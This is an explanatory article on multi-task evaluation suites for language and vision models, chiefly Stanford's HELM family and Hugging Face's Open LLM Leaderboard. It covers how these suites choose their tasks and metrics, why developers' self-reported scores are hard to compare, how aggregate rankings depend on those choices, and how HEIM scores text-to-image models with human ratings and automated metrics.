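# Multi-task evaluation suites for language and vision models, and how their aggregate rankings are built

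## What a multi-task evaluation suite is

A multi-task evaluation suite is a fixed collection of tests for AI models, together with rules for running the tests and scoring the answers. Its operators test many models under the same conditions, put the results in one table, and usually combine each model's results into a single score, which they use to rank the models. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford University, tests models that work with text. It has two sister suites, HEIM for models that generate images and VHELM for models that interpret them. Other suites include the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the model-hosting company Hugging Face ran for openly available large language models (LLMs), and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a firm that tracks AI models and the companies hosting them.

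In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) observe that people use evaluation scores to decide whether a model is fit to deploy and to think about what rules it needs.

### What a model has to do in a test

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. As Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains, the model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. A tester who wants to know whether a model understands contract law can only read what it writes or compare the probabilities it gives to the permitted answers.

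A vision-language model takes in images as well as text. According to *VHELM* (2024), a common way to test one is visual question answering, in which the model answers a question about a picture. Text-to-image models instead produce a picture from a written prompt. Their output is harder to mark because no answer key lists the correct picture. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023), the paper behind HEIM, therefore uses human ratings (how well the picture matches the prompt, from 1 to 5) alongside scores that a program computes.

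A task, which HELM calls a "scenario", is one test within a suite, made of many questions or prompts of one kind. A metric is the rule that turns a model's answers on a task into a number. The simplest of the many metrics is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. A higher number is better on some metrics and worse on others. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a score of 0.31, which is good if the metric measures toxic language and poor if it measures working code.

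The prompt usually contains more than the question, as in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). A prompt for its high-school mathematics questions opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on that subject. A solved example follows, which asks how many numbers there are from 25 to 100 and gives four options and the correct answer (B, for 76). The prompt can include up to five such examples before the real question, whose answer is left blank for the model to complete. This is called few-shot prompting, or zero-shot if the prompt has no examples.

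The examples help largely by showing the model what form of answer the tester wants. To illustrate the problem, Hugging Face invents a case in which a model ranks the right letter above the three wrong ones but would have written "Zygote" if allowed to answer freely.

Researchers run a suite with software called an evaluation harness, which builds the prompts, queries the models and computes the metrics. For its first round of results, the HELM team sent about 17 million queries to 30 models, which cost $38,001 for the commercial models and took about 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time for the open ones. A harness's results go into a score table, with one row per model and one column per task. A leaderboard is a public page that shows such a table with the models in order, generally by an aggregate score, a single number computed from each model's row. Harnesses and leaderboards are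 easy to confuse because a leaderboard may have little software of its own. The Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, was a wrapper around a harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab.

### From GLUE to the Open LLM Leaderboard

Modern multi-task suites start with GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Most language-understanding systems at the time did only one task, and Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wanted to encourage models that could apply what they learned from one task to another. They assembled nine English tasks from existing datasets. In one, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical; in another, whether a film review is favourable; in several, whether one sentence follows from another. The test answers for four of the datasets were private, so developers had to upload their models' answers to a website for scoring.

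In just over a year, models left little room for improvement on GLUE. By July 2019 the best model scored 88.4, compared with an estimated 87.1 for people without special training. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced eight harder tasks in response. Two were the hardest tasks from GLUE, and the rest came from an open call that drew about 30 proposals. A typical question gives the sentence "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and asks whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass had been cut.

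Both suites supplied training examples, and developers normally fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, on each task before testing it. By 2020 the largest models could perform tasks without fine-tuning. Their initial training had also covered a great deal of text, including all of Wikipedia, but existing tests measured little of the knowledge in it. Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU to measure that knowledge directly, using only zero-shot and few-shot prompts. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, many from practice papers for professional and university examinations. Random guessing scores 25%. Three of the four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about that, the largest scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at roughly 90%. MMLU is itself a multi-task test, but the Open LLM Leaderboard later used all of it as one task among several.

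EleutherAI's harness, from 2021, provides software for running existing tests and adds no new questions. Older tests often had no official code for prompting a model, so each research group wrote its own, and details went missing. Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, say its purpose is to run any test on any model in a repeatable way. They deliberately take no position on which tests matter.

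BIG-bench (2022) was designed to cover a broad range of tasks. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), its organisers thought existing tests were too narrow, and too often aimed at things models could already do, to reveal new abilities as models grew. Anyone could submit a task, and *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) counts 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. The best models at first averaged under 20 on a scale where human experts would score close to 100.

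By then the field had plenty of tasks but lacked results for the same models tested on the same ones, which HELM set out to supply later in 2022. The Open LLM Leaderboard followed in 2023, because a team at Hugging Face had tried to reproduce and compare the published results of several models and found it nearly impossible, according to *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. So the team ran the models itself, using the same questions in the same order.

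The Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM are no longer adding results. In a March 2025 post on Hugging Face's site, burtenshaw declared the Open LLM Leaderboard retired, and Hugging Face now lists it as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the software since 1 June 2026, but its leaderboards receive no new evaluations.

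### Why the developers' own numbers were not enough

A developer who releases a model nearly always publishes test scores with it. Why not simply collect those?

Language models are hard to compare when their published scores come from different tests. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) counted 405 datasets across the published evaluations of more than 40 language models. Google's T5 and a model from Anthropic, both prominent, shared no datasets in the papers that introduced them, and some models had no public results. On average, a model in HELM had previously been tested on only 17.9% of the suite's core tasks, even counting tests by anyone under any conditions. HELM raised that average to 96.0%.

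Published scores are also hard to compare when models were tested under different conditions. On HellaSwag, a popular test of common sense, the published result for T5 came after fine-tuning and the one for GPT-3 came from prompting. Using few-shot prompting for both would not have been enough to make the results comparable. Liang and colleagues point to cases where changing details of the prompt moves the same model from 30% to 80% on the same task.

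Differences in prompting can change which model scores higher. Mai and Liang (2024) note in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* that Google compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% on MMLU with GPT-4's reported 86.4%, but used a more elaborate prompting method for Gemini Ultra than the ordinary five-example prompt behind GPT-4's score. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

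Even the same questions with five examples each can give different results if the code differs. Hugging Face ran Meta's LLaMA-65B on MMLU with three programs. It scored 63.7% with HELM's, 63.6% with the original one and 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness as it then stood. A rival model, Falcon-40B, scored 57.1%, 55.8% and 52.7%. LLaMA-65B therefore beats Falcon-40B with two of the programs and loses with the third. (The harness's contributors have since brought it into line with the original.)

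This is partly salesmanship, but there are other reasons for it. Biderman and colleagues call evaluations "advertisements" and complain that developers in effect "grade their own homework". However, few-shot prompting was not yet common when the T5 paper came out, and a team that wants to compare its model with one that only another company can run has little choice but to copy that company's figures.

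The habit persists despite the suites that were meant to end it. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open models. Developers had rerun the competing models under one setup in 8 of the reports, and had copied some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere in 22. Two language models read the reports and agreed well on these items, but no person has yet checked their work. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the leading developers still share no common set of tests and tend to publish results on the ones that suit their own models. When Batzner and colleagues gathered results for 22,235 models on 2,273 tests, the results came in 31 formats. On average across those formats, fewer than a quarter of the records gave the temperature, the setting that controls how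 random a model's choice of words is.

A suite removes much of this, though probably not all. When Mai and Liang reran MMLU, they tried to give every model identical prompts but could not. Anthropic's interface rejected the standard format for Claude 2, and Claude 3 replied in whole sentences until they added an instruction to answer with a single letter. Identical prompts may also be unfair. Liang and colleagues concede that a model that does badly in HELM might do well with a prompt that suits it better. A suite's results therefore describe performance under that suite's conditions, but they are still much more informative than scores collected from press releases.

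### Three models and three tasks

Suppose an operator has done all this properly and has a clean score table. The table here is a very small, invented example. Every score is out of 100, and the bottom row gives the scores a model would get by guessing.

| | Two-option quiz | Free-answer mathematics | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 20 |
| Model B | 80 | 45 | 22 |
| Model C | 70 | 50 | 25 |
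| *Guessing* | *50* | *0* | *0* |

You can't tell from the table which model is best, because B wins the quiz, A wins mathematics and C wins translation. A has the biggest lead in any column, 20 points over C in mathematics, but it comes last in the other two. C's only win is by 3 points, but it is never last. It also isn't clear that a point means the same thing in every column. A's 60 on the quiz is only 10 points above what guessing would score, whereas all 60 points would be above that level in mathematics. The 5-point gap between A and C in translation might be large or small for that metric.

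An operator who wants a ranking builds it in four steps. The first is to choose the tasks. Without the mathematics column, A would be last on every task. The second is to score the answers, where the choice of which program to run was enough to reverse the order of LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B. The third is to combine the scores in each row into one number, which means deciding, openly or not, how much a quiz point counts relative to a translation point. The fourth is to interpret the resulting order, including whether C's 3-point win would hold on a new set of sentences to translate, and whether the top model suits somebody who only wants help with mathematics.

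## How the language suites choose their tasks

The operators of a suite can list what people might want from a language model and look for tests to cover it, or they can pick a few good existing tests. HELM started from such a list in 2022. The Open LLM Leaderboard always used a small selection of existing tests, and HELM later moved most of the way towards that approach. By 2025, HELM's main ranking used five tests, three of which were also on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

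### HELM's map of uses

Liang and colleagues describe earlier suites such as SuperGLUE and BIG-bench as collections of datasets, each with its standard metric, usually accuracy. Even a very large collection can leave it unclear what is missing. The HELM team therefore wrote down what it wanted to test before choosing any datasets.

Each unit of the map is a scenario, which combines a domain, a language and a task in the narrow sense of a kind of work, such as summarising. The domain covers the type of text, who wrote it or whom it is about, and when it was written. A scenario might be answering questions in English about clinical notes that doctors write today, or detecting toxic Arabic tweets from Egypt.

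To choose the kinds of task, Liang and colleagues took the list of topics at ACL 2022, a major conference on language processing, and noted the standard tasks under each. They admit that deciding what counts as standard was partly subjective. They also point out that companies were already offering models for uses that researchers had hardly studied, and that nobody can list all the uses of a technology before it exists.

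"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" (HELM) covers tasks, domains and varieties of English separately because there are too many combinations to test. This could miss a combination that matters, such as toxicity detection on text by marginalised groups. HELM includes only tasks whose results a user would see directly. This excludes parsing and other intermediate steps, as well as judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is common in GLUE. HELM also omits translation, because it tests models only in English, and leaves dialogue to a companion project.

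Six kinds of work remained, which the team covered with 16 "core" scenarios.

| Kind of work | Core scenarios | What the model works on |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering (9) | NaturalQuestions (two versions), NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | Google searches, with and without a Wikipedia passage to consult; books and film scripts; conversations; yes/no questions; common sense; elementary science; popular misconceptions; academic subjects |
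| Information retrieval (2) | MS MARCO (two versions) | Web passages to rank by relevance to a search |
| Summarisation (2) | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | News articles |
| Sentiment analysis (1) | IMDB | Film reviews |
| Toxicity detection (1) | CivilComments | Readers' comments on 50 news sites |
| Miscellaneous classification (1) | RAFT | Eleven real sorting jobs, such as labelling a bank's customer queries |

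The team often chose datasets for practical reasons. It included only one sentiment test because it lacked the engineering time for more, and it chose IMDB because other researchers had already made edited versions of its reviews to test models' robustness. CivilComments labels the social groups that each comment mentions, so the team could compare a model's accuracy on comments about different groups. RAFT represents unusual classification tasks, which are too varied to list in full.

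Another 26 "targeted" scenarios look at particular skills and risks, in seven families:

- Language: predicting text in several varieties of English, including African American English, and telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.
- Knowledge: recalling facts, for instance in WikiFact, a test the team made itself.
- Reasoning: school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and artificial logic puzzles, among others.
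- Memorisation and copyright: whether the model reproduces long passages of books word for word.
- Disinformation: whether it can write convincing headlines for a given thesis, or text that urges people to act in a certain way.
- Bias: in BBQ, for example, questions about people from different social groups, some of which the text doesn't give enough information to answer.
- Toxicity: what the model writes after a prompt that is itself toxic.

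Of the 42 scenarios, 21 were new to mainstream evaluation of language models.

### Seven qualities

Liang and colleagues also chose which qualities of a model's output to measure. They listed 32 qualities that researchers study at AI conferences, from accuracy to emotional intelligence. They kept seven categories of metric that an outsider could measure on any model by sending it prompts and recording its output, including the probabilities it gives to words. They excluded privacy and environmental impact because measuring them requires knowledge of how the developer built the model. They also excluded interpretability, which requires a look inside the model, and trustworthiness and legality, which depend on the society in which people use it.

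| Category | What it measures | Relation to accuracy among the 30 models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model is right, or how closely its text matches a reference answer | |
| Calibration | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right | Positive on some tests, negative on others |
| Robustness | Accuracy on the worst of several altered versions of a question, for example with typing errors | Strong correlation |
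| Fairness | The same, with alterations such as a change of dialect | Strong correlation |
| Bias | Whether the model's writing neglects or stereotypes social groups | Little variation between models on the core scenarios |
| Toxicity | How much of the model's writing is abusive or hateful | Little variation between models on the core scenarios |
| Efficiency | What it costs to train the model and to run it | No strong trade-off overall, but within a family the larger models are more accurate and cost more |

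A well-calibrated model that is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers gets about 70 of them right. Fairness was harder to measure because most datasets don't record who wrote a text or whom it concerns. Liang and colleagues therefore mainly altered the wording of questions, a method that works on nearly any dataset but may be less precise. They use the anatomy questions in MMLU to show what the results for one test might look like, with an accuracy of 0.571 that falls to 0.551 on the robustness measure and 0.524 on the fairness measure.

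Other suites mostly measured accuracy and left matters like toxicity to separate tests. The HELM team wanted to measure all seven categories of metrics on every core scenario, and managed 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and category, or 87.5%. They did this to expose trade-offs in the situations where people would use the models, and to keep the categories other than accuracy from being neglected. They tested the 30 models on nearly all of the core scenarios, and the few gaps come from technical problems with particular models.

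The correlations in the table suggest that the seven categories gave a good deal of overlapping information about which model is better. That isn't surprising for robustness and fairness, which both measure accuracy on altered versions of the same questions.

### What HELM listed as missing

Because the HELM team had mapped out what a suite could test, it could list what its own suite lacked. The list covers missing scenarios, metrics, targeted evaluations, models and ways of prompting. HELM did not test question answering in neglected dialects of English, include texts by elderly people or measure trustworthiness. It also left out every language but English, including Fula, a West African language that more than 65 million people speak but for which researchers have very few resources. The team had also not tested some closed models that it expected to do well, including Google's PaLM.

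Liang and colleagues note that few if any datasets exist for large parts of their taxonomy, so what HELM tests still depends heavily on what other researchers happened to build. Question answering, which has hundreds of datasets, accounts for nine of the 16 core scenarios. Toxicity detection accounts for one, although Liang and colleagues consider its stakes "as high as they can be", citing failures of content moderation that contributed to the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. In a plain average over the core scenarios, question answering would have more than half of the weight, though nobody on the team argued that it should.

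### The Open LLM Leaderboard's two lists

Hugging Face built its Open LLM Leaderboard for a narrower purpose, to compare openly available models on tests that people already cited. Version 1 included ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. HELM also used all of these except ARC, with GSM8K as a targeted scenario and the other three as core scenarios.

After about a year, Hugging Face replaced the whole list. Models had reached ordinary human performance on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC, and some developers had trained on GSM8K and TruthfulQA or very similar material. MMLU also contained mistakes. For version 2, Hugging Face looked for high-quality tests that had reliable metrics, showed little sign of contamination (test questions in the models' training data) and measured skills its users cared about. It wanted to cover knowledge, reasoning over short and long texts,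 difficult mathematics, and tasks whose scores agree with people's preferences between models.

| Test | What it asks | Why Hugging Face chose it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Questions in the style of MMLU, with ten options where MMLU has four | More of the questions need reasoning, and experts had reviewed them to reduce errors |
| GPQA | Biology, physics and chemistry questions from PhD-level specialists | Very hard for anyone outside the field; restricted access makes contamination less likely |
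| MuSR | Murder mysteries and puzzles about placing objects or assigning teams, each about 1,000 words long | The model must reason over a long text, and few models beat guessing |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems from a set of high-school mathematics competitions | Tests advanced mathematics |
| IFEval | Explicit instructions, such as to include a keyword or use a certain format | A strict check is possible because only the form of the reply counts |
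| BBH | 23 tasks from BIG-bench, including multi-step arithmetic and sarcasm | Objective metrics and enough questions for meaningful statistics; models had originally done worse than people; scores track human preference |

This is a sensible list, and the four areas amount to a rough map. But the reasons in the last column are mostly about the quality of each test. They don't say why mathematics should be one of the six and summarising a document shouldn't. (The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index also works from a list of separate tests.)

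Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests on spare capacity in its own computing cluster. By the time of version 2, it had evaluated about 7,500 models, compared with HELM's first 30. Evaluating that many would have been hard with HELM's larger suite of 42 scenarios and seven categories of metric.

Version 2 also shows how much a ranking depends on which six tests are chosen. MMLU-Pro and BBH scores rise and fall together, so whatever they have in common counts roughly twice in the average. IFEval favours models trained for chat, while other tests can count against them. On GPQA, the chat version of Meta's Llama-3-70B scored 4.92 and the version without that training scored 19.67, on a scale where guessing scores 0. Chat versions sometimes did considerably worse on MATH as well, apparently because they are so wordy. Replacing IFEval with a second mathematics test would probably move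 chat models down the ranking. When Hugging Face compared the leaders before and after the switch to version 2's tests, it named five whose positions had stayed fairly stable.

### From 42 scenarios to five tests

A year after the original release, Liang, Mai and colleagues, in *HELM Lite*, called the first version, by then HELM Classic, comprehensive but "quite heavyweight". HELM Lite covered capabilities only, and they gave a reason for each of the main cuts:

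- HELM Classic had run each test three times with different solved examples in the prompt. HELM Lite runs it once. Single results vary more as a consequence, but the team hoped that averages over all the tests would be stable.
- The team stopped altering the questions, and so stopped measuring robustness and fairness, because these had followed accuracy so closely.
- Calibration went because many newer models no longer revealed their probabilities to outside users.
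- So did perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a body of text. It needs the same probabilities, and on long documents it is awkward to calculate.
- Information retrieval was too expensive, since the model has to judge every passage separately.

The new list had ten scenarios. NarrativeQA, OpenBookQA, MMLU and both versions of NaturalQuestions had been core scenarios in HELM Classic. Two more, GSM8K and MATH, test mathematics, and Hugging Face later used the hardest level of MATH. The other three extended HELM to new fields: medicine (MedQA, which uses questions from US medical licensing exams), legal interpretation (LegalBench) and translation from five languages into English (WMT14).

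HELM Lite also samples within the scenarios it selects, taking at most 1,000 questions from each and only five of LegalBench's 162 tasks. Its MMLU column, like HELM Classic's, covers five of the 57 subjects: abstract algebra, chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. The Open LLM Leaderboard's MMLU column covered all 57, so its scores and HELM's were based on different sets of questions.

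The HELM Lite post gives no reason for also dropping summarisation, sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and RAFT, but the results of HELM Classic suggest one for some of them. On both summarisation datasets, automatic scores largely missed differences in quality that the team could see. Many models were already very accurate on the film reviews used for sentiment analysis. Most did poorly on toxicity detection, where OPT, a large open model from Meta, scored 50.1%, about what guessing would give. A test doesn't help much with ranking models if nearly all of them do well or score close to chance.

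GPT-4 ranked first overall on HELM Lite, but other models beat it on several tasks. Yi-34B, a much smaller model, had the top score on NarrativeQA, and Llama 2 70B had the top score on NaturalQuestions without the passage. GPT-4 Turbo did best on the medical questions and Palmyra X V3 on translation. In their post on HELM Lite, Liang and colleagues warn against over-interpreting the ranking, because it leaves out abilities such as following open-ended instructions.

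HELM Capabilities, which Stanford CRFM (2025) (the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, where HELM was developed) released in March 2025, went further. It has one test for each of five abilities:

- MMLU-Pro for general knowledge.
- GPQA for reasoning.
- IFEval for following instructions.
- WildBench for dialogue, where other language models grade each reply against a checklist.
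- Omni-MATH for mathematics at the level of international olympiads, where other language models decide whether the final answer matches the correct one.

No test contributes more than 1,000 questions, and GPQA has 448. The first three tests are also on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. So within three years, a team that started from a map of all language use and a team that started from popular tests had chosen largely the same tests. This overlap might mean that the tests are good, but it also makes agreement between the two rankings weaker confirmation than it looks, because they share so many questions.

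With so few tests, any one of them can decide the ranking. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash led HELM Capabilities with a mean score of 0.679, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Because the mean covers five scores, a difference of 0.025 on one test is enough to produce that lead. Stanford CRFM attributes Gemini's first place mainly to its high score on Omni-MATH. Claude scored highest on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, Palmyra-X-004 on IFEval, and DeepSeek v3 on WildBench. If the team had used a different mathematics test, or none, Claude might well have ranked first.

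### Separate boards

Many of the topics dropped from the main ranking now have their own rankings. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 24 models on five safety tests covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)* mentions further leaderboards for medicine (MedHELM), finance, multilingual ability, world knowledge and compliance with regulations. A hospital choosing a model should find a medical leaderboard more useful than a general one, because HELM Classic's core scenarios included nothing on medical examinations or clinical work apart from a RAFT task on detecting the side effects of drugs.

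HELM Long Context, from September 2025, tests whether models can use very long inputs, such as a whole novel. It ranked models in much the same order as HELM Capabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order), so it added little for readers who only wanted to know which model was best. That may not hold for other models, because Stanford CRFM picked these for their strong results on HELM Capabilities. The scores were more informative, because they showed a weakness that a general ranking doesn't. In one of the five tasks, the user has made the same request several times in a long conversation, for instance for a riddle about cars, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular request, such as the sixth. The best score was 0.256, although an ordinary computer program could do this easily.

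HELM Arabic, from December 2025, fills one of the gaps that the 2022 paper identified. Its seven tests include school examination questions from several Arab countries and a safety test for the region. Stanford CRFM produced it with Arabic.AI, whose own model came first overall and scored highest on six of the seven tests. The suite uses established tests, and the team publishes every prompt and reply, so outsiders can check the result. Arabic.AI's involvement is still a reason for caution, because the choice of tasks and rules can strongly affect the ranking. The rules here excluded any model whose step-by-step "thinking" mode could not be switched off.

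### HELM in maintenance mode

Under HELM's maintenance policy, which took effect on 1 June 2026, the existing leaderboards stay online, but models released since then will not appear in any official HELM ranking. The top model on HELM Capabilities was the best of those Stanford CRFM tested while the project was active, and newer models may be well ahead of it.

People can still use the software. Its volunteer maintainers accept code for notable new models and tests, and Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* explains how to rerun a board from its published configuration files. A company could therefore test a new model under HELM's conditions and compare the result with the old table. This will get harder as developers withdraw old models and change the interfaces through which the software reaches them. WildBench is especially vulnerable because its scores on HELM Capabilities are averages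 from three judge models, two of them available only from the companies that made them. If either company withdraws its model, nobody will be able to repeat the grading exactly.

The published numbers can also still change. An erratum of 3 June 2026, two days after maintenance mode began, corrects Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025). A bug had left out the passages for some reading-comprehension questions, so models had answered without them. The correction changed some scores slightly.

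### What the shorter lists lost

Calibration is probably the most serious loss. A bank that wants software to handle routine queries and pass doubtful ones to a person needs to know whether the model's confidence is reliable, and accuracy is a poor guide to that. In HELM Classic, higher accuracy went with worse calibration on HellaSwag and better calibration on OpenBookQA. In 2022, calibration met the team's requirement that an outsider be able to measure it. A year later, it no longer did for many of the newer models, so the team dropped it without concluding that it was unimportant.

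The case for dropping robustness and fairness is stronger, because they put models in nearly the same order as accuracy does and so add little to a ranking. However, a user may care more about the size of a drop than about the order, and some drops were large. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA with 72.6%, but scored 38.9% on the robustness measure. In the toxicity test, OPT fell from 51.3% to 8.8% on comments mentioning Black people and from 50.8% to 24.3% on comments mentioning White people, a difference that accuracy alone would not show. The correlation also comes from 30 models from 2022, and HELM Lite can't show whether it still holds because it doesn't measure robustness or fairness.

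Moving harms to a separate board has little effect on the ranking, because bias and toxicity were low on the core scenarios and similar for every model. But one result from the targeted tests supports the original plan of measuring everything together. On BBQ, the three most accurate models were text-davinci-002 from OpenAI (89.5%), T0++ (48.4%) and TNLG v2 (44.9%). They were also the only three whose answers to the ambiguous questions leaned the same way as prejudices in society. Someone choosing among the top three by accuracy alone would have picked a model with this bias without knowing it. Readers can still compare a model's results on HELM Capabilities and HELM Safety if it is on both boards, but they have to think to do so.

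HELM Capabilities has a shorter task list than HELM Classic, but it includes a test of open-ended dialogue and a test of following detailed instructions, both of which HELM Classic lacked. Its questions are also much harder, which helps distinguish the top models when their scores are close.

Neither HELM Lite nor HELM Capabilities includes anything like RAFT, a set of eleven varied tasks that real organisations needed done. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model in HELM Classic and did consistently well on most of RAFT. But on one task, the initial screening of papers for a review related to charitable donations, it scored 40.8%, while several models that ranked below it overall scored 97.5%.

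## How the image and vision suites are built

HEIM, from 2023, tests text-to-image models such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2, and VHELM, from 2024, tests vision-language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The two suites need different scoring methods because a program can often check a written answer about a picture, but thousands of different pictures would suit a prompt like "a large bus sitting next to a very tall building".

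Neither suite has taken on new models since HELM went into maintenance mode.

### From aspect to metric in HEIM

Following HELM, the HEIM team split every test into four parts: an aspect, a scenario, an adaptation and a metric. The aspect is the quality being tested, such as originality. A scenario in HEIM is a set of prompts for one use, such as designing logos, and the adaptation is how the tester puts those prompts to the model.

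Testing whether a model works in Hindi, for example, falls under the aspect of multilinguality. For the scenario, the team took captions of everyday photographs from MS-COCO, a widely used dataset, and translated them with Google's translation service. The adaptation was zero-shot prompting with the model's default settings. For the metric, people rated from 1 to 5 how well each generated image matched its caption, and the team compared the average with the one for the English captions. DALL-E 2 averaged 4.438 in English. Its average was 0.162 lower in Spanish, 0.536 lower in Chinese and 2.640 lower in Hindi. The Hindi average was therefore about 1.8, slightly below the rating of 2, which means "significant discrepancies".

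*Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* evaluates 26 models on 12 aspects, using 62 scenarios (counting each variation on a set of prompts) and 25 metrics. Before that, developers and researchers had tested only 11% of the possible pairs of model and aspect, and nobody had tested any of these models on six of the aspects.

| Aspect | Example of a scenario | Main ways of scoring |
|---|---|---|
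| Alignment (does the picture match the text?) | "A black apple and a green backpack" | Human rating; CLIPScore |
| Quality (does it look like a real photograph?) | MS-COCO captions | Human rating; Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) |
| Aesthetics | MS-COCO captions with "oil painting" or another style added | Human rating; a program that predicts how attractive people will find a picture |
| Originality | Logos, magazine covers | Human rating; a watermark detector |
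| Reasoning | "A photo of 3 suitcases" | A program that finds and counts objects; human rating of alignment |
| Knowledge | Names of 99 historical figures | Human rating of alignment; CLIPScore |
| Bias | "A photo of the face of a chef" | Balance of genders and skin tones |
| Toxicity | Real users' prompts that tend to produce unsuitable pictures | Share of pictures that detectors flag |
| Fairness | Captions with female words in place of male ones, or in African American English | Change in alignment |
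| Robustness | Captions with typing errors | Change in alignment |
| Multilinguality | Captions in Chinese, Hindi and Spanish | Change in alignment |
| Efficiency | Any | Time taken to make a picture |

To measure gender bias, the suite has a model draw eight pictures for a prompt, and CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, labels each one male or female. The bias score is the distance between the share of pictures labeled female and one half. If one chef in eight is labeled female, the share is 0.125 and the score is 0.375, where 0 is perfect balance and 0.5 is the worst possible result. Skin tone bias is measured similarly, with ten tones and an even spread as the ideal. A model that draws faces badly might get a good gender score simply because CLIP's labels for blurred faces could come out close to half and half.

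### Human ratings and automated metrics

The team hired raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. At least five people rated each picture, and each aspect had at least 100 pictures. If those minimums apply to each of the 26 models, a single rating question needs at least 13,000 answers. An automated metric would cost far less, but it could replace the raters only if it agreed with them.

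CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well a picture fits its prompt. FID doesn't judge single pictures at all. It compares a large set of generated pictures (30,000 in HEIM) with the real photographs that belong to the same captions, and measures how far apart the two sets are. The aesthetics predictor comes from LAION, the group behind a large public collection of images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the correlations with human ratings were:

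| Aspect | Automated metric | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | CLIPScore | 0.42 |
| Quality | FID | 0.59 |
| Aesthetics | LAION predictor | 0.39 |

The automated measures agree with human raters so weakly that the choice between them changes which model ranks first. The automated measures of aesthetics favoured Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, Dreamlike Diffusion and Openjourney, all versions of the open model Stable Diffusion with extra training. The human raters' top choice was Promptist, which rewrites the user's prompt before passing it to Stable Diffusion, followed by Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and DALL-E 2. The problem also extends beyond alignment, because the automated versions of fairness, robustness and multilinguality all measure changes in CLIPScore.

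The HEIM team found that human raters agreed well on alignment and photorealism. It expected ratings of beauty and originality to vary more, and artists or lawyers might also disagree with the general public on these qualities, so it did not draw strong conclusions from those two ratings alone.

### Reading HEIM's results

HEIM summarises its results as win rates. A model's win rate on a metric is the chance that it beats another model picked at random. With 26 models, one that beats all 25 others scores 1.0, and one that beats only one other scores 0.04. The table shows the results for six of the models. A higher number is always better, so a high score under gender bias means little bias.

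| Model | Alignment | Quality | Aesthetics | Reasoning | Gender bias | Toxicity | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0.971 | 1.0 | 0.843 | 0.993 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 0.851 | 0.96 | 0.843 | 0.527 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.691 | 0.88 | 0.667 | 0.673 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Promptist + Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.589 | 0.04 | 0.883 | 0.527 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
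| GigaGAN | 0.434 | 0.48 | 0.167 | 0.633 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 1.0 |
| minDALL-E | 0.154 | 0.32 | 0.483 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

DALL-E 2 wins 97.1% of its comparisons on alignment but only 10% on gender bias, while minDALL-E, a much smaller model from Kakao Brain, wins 15.4% and 100%. Someone illustrating a technical manual may care more about alignment, and someone making pictures of doctors for a hospital website may care more about gender bias, so they could reasonably choose different models from this table.

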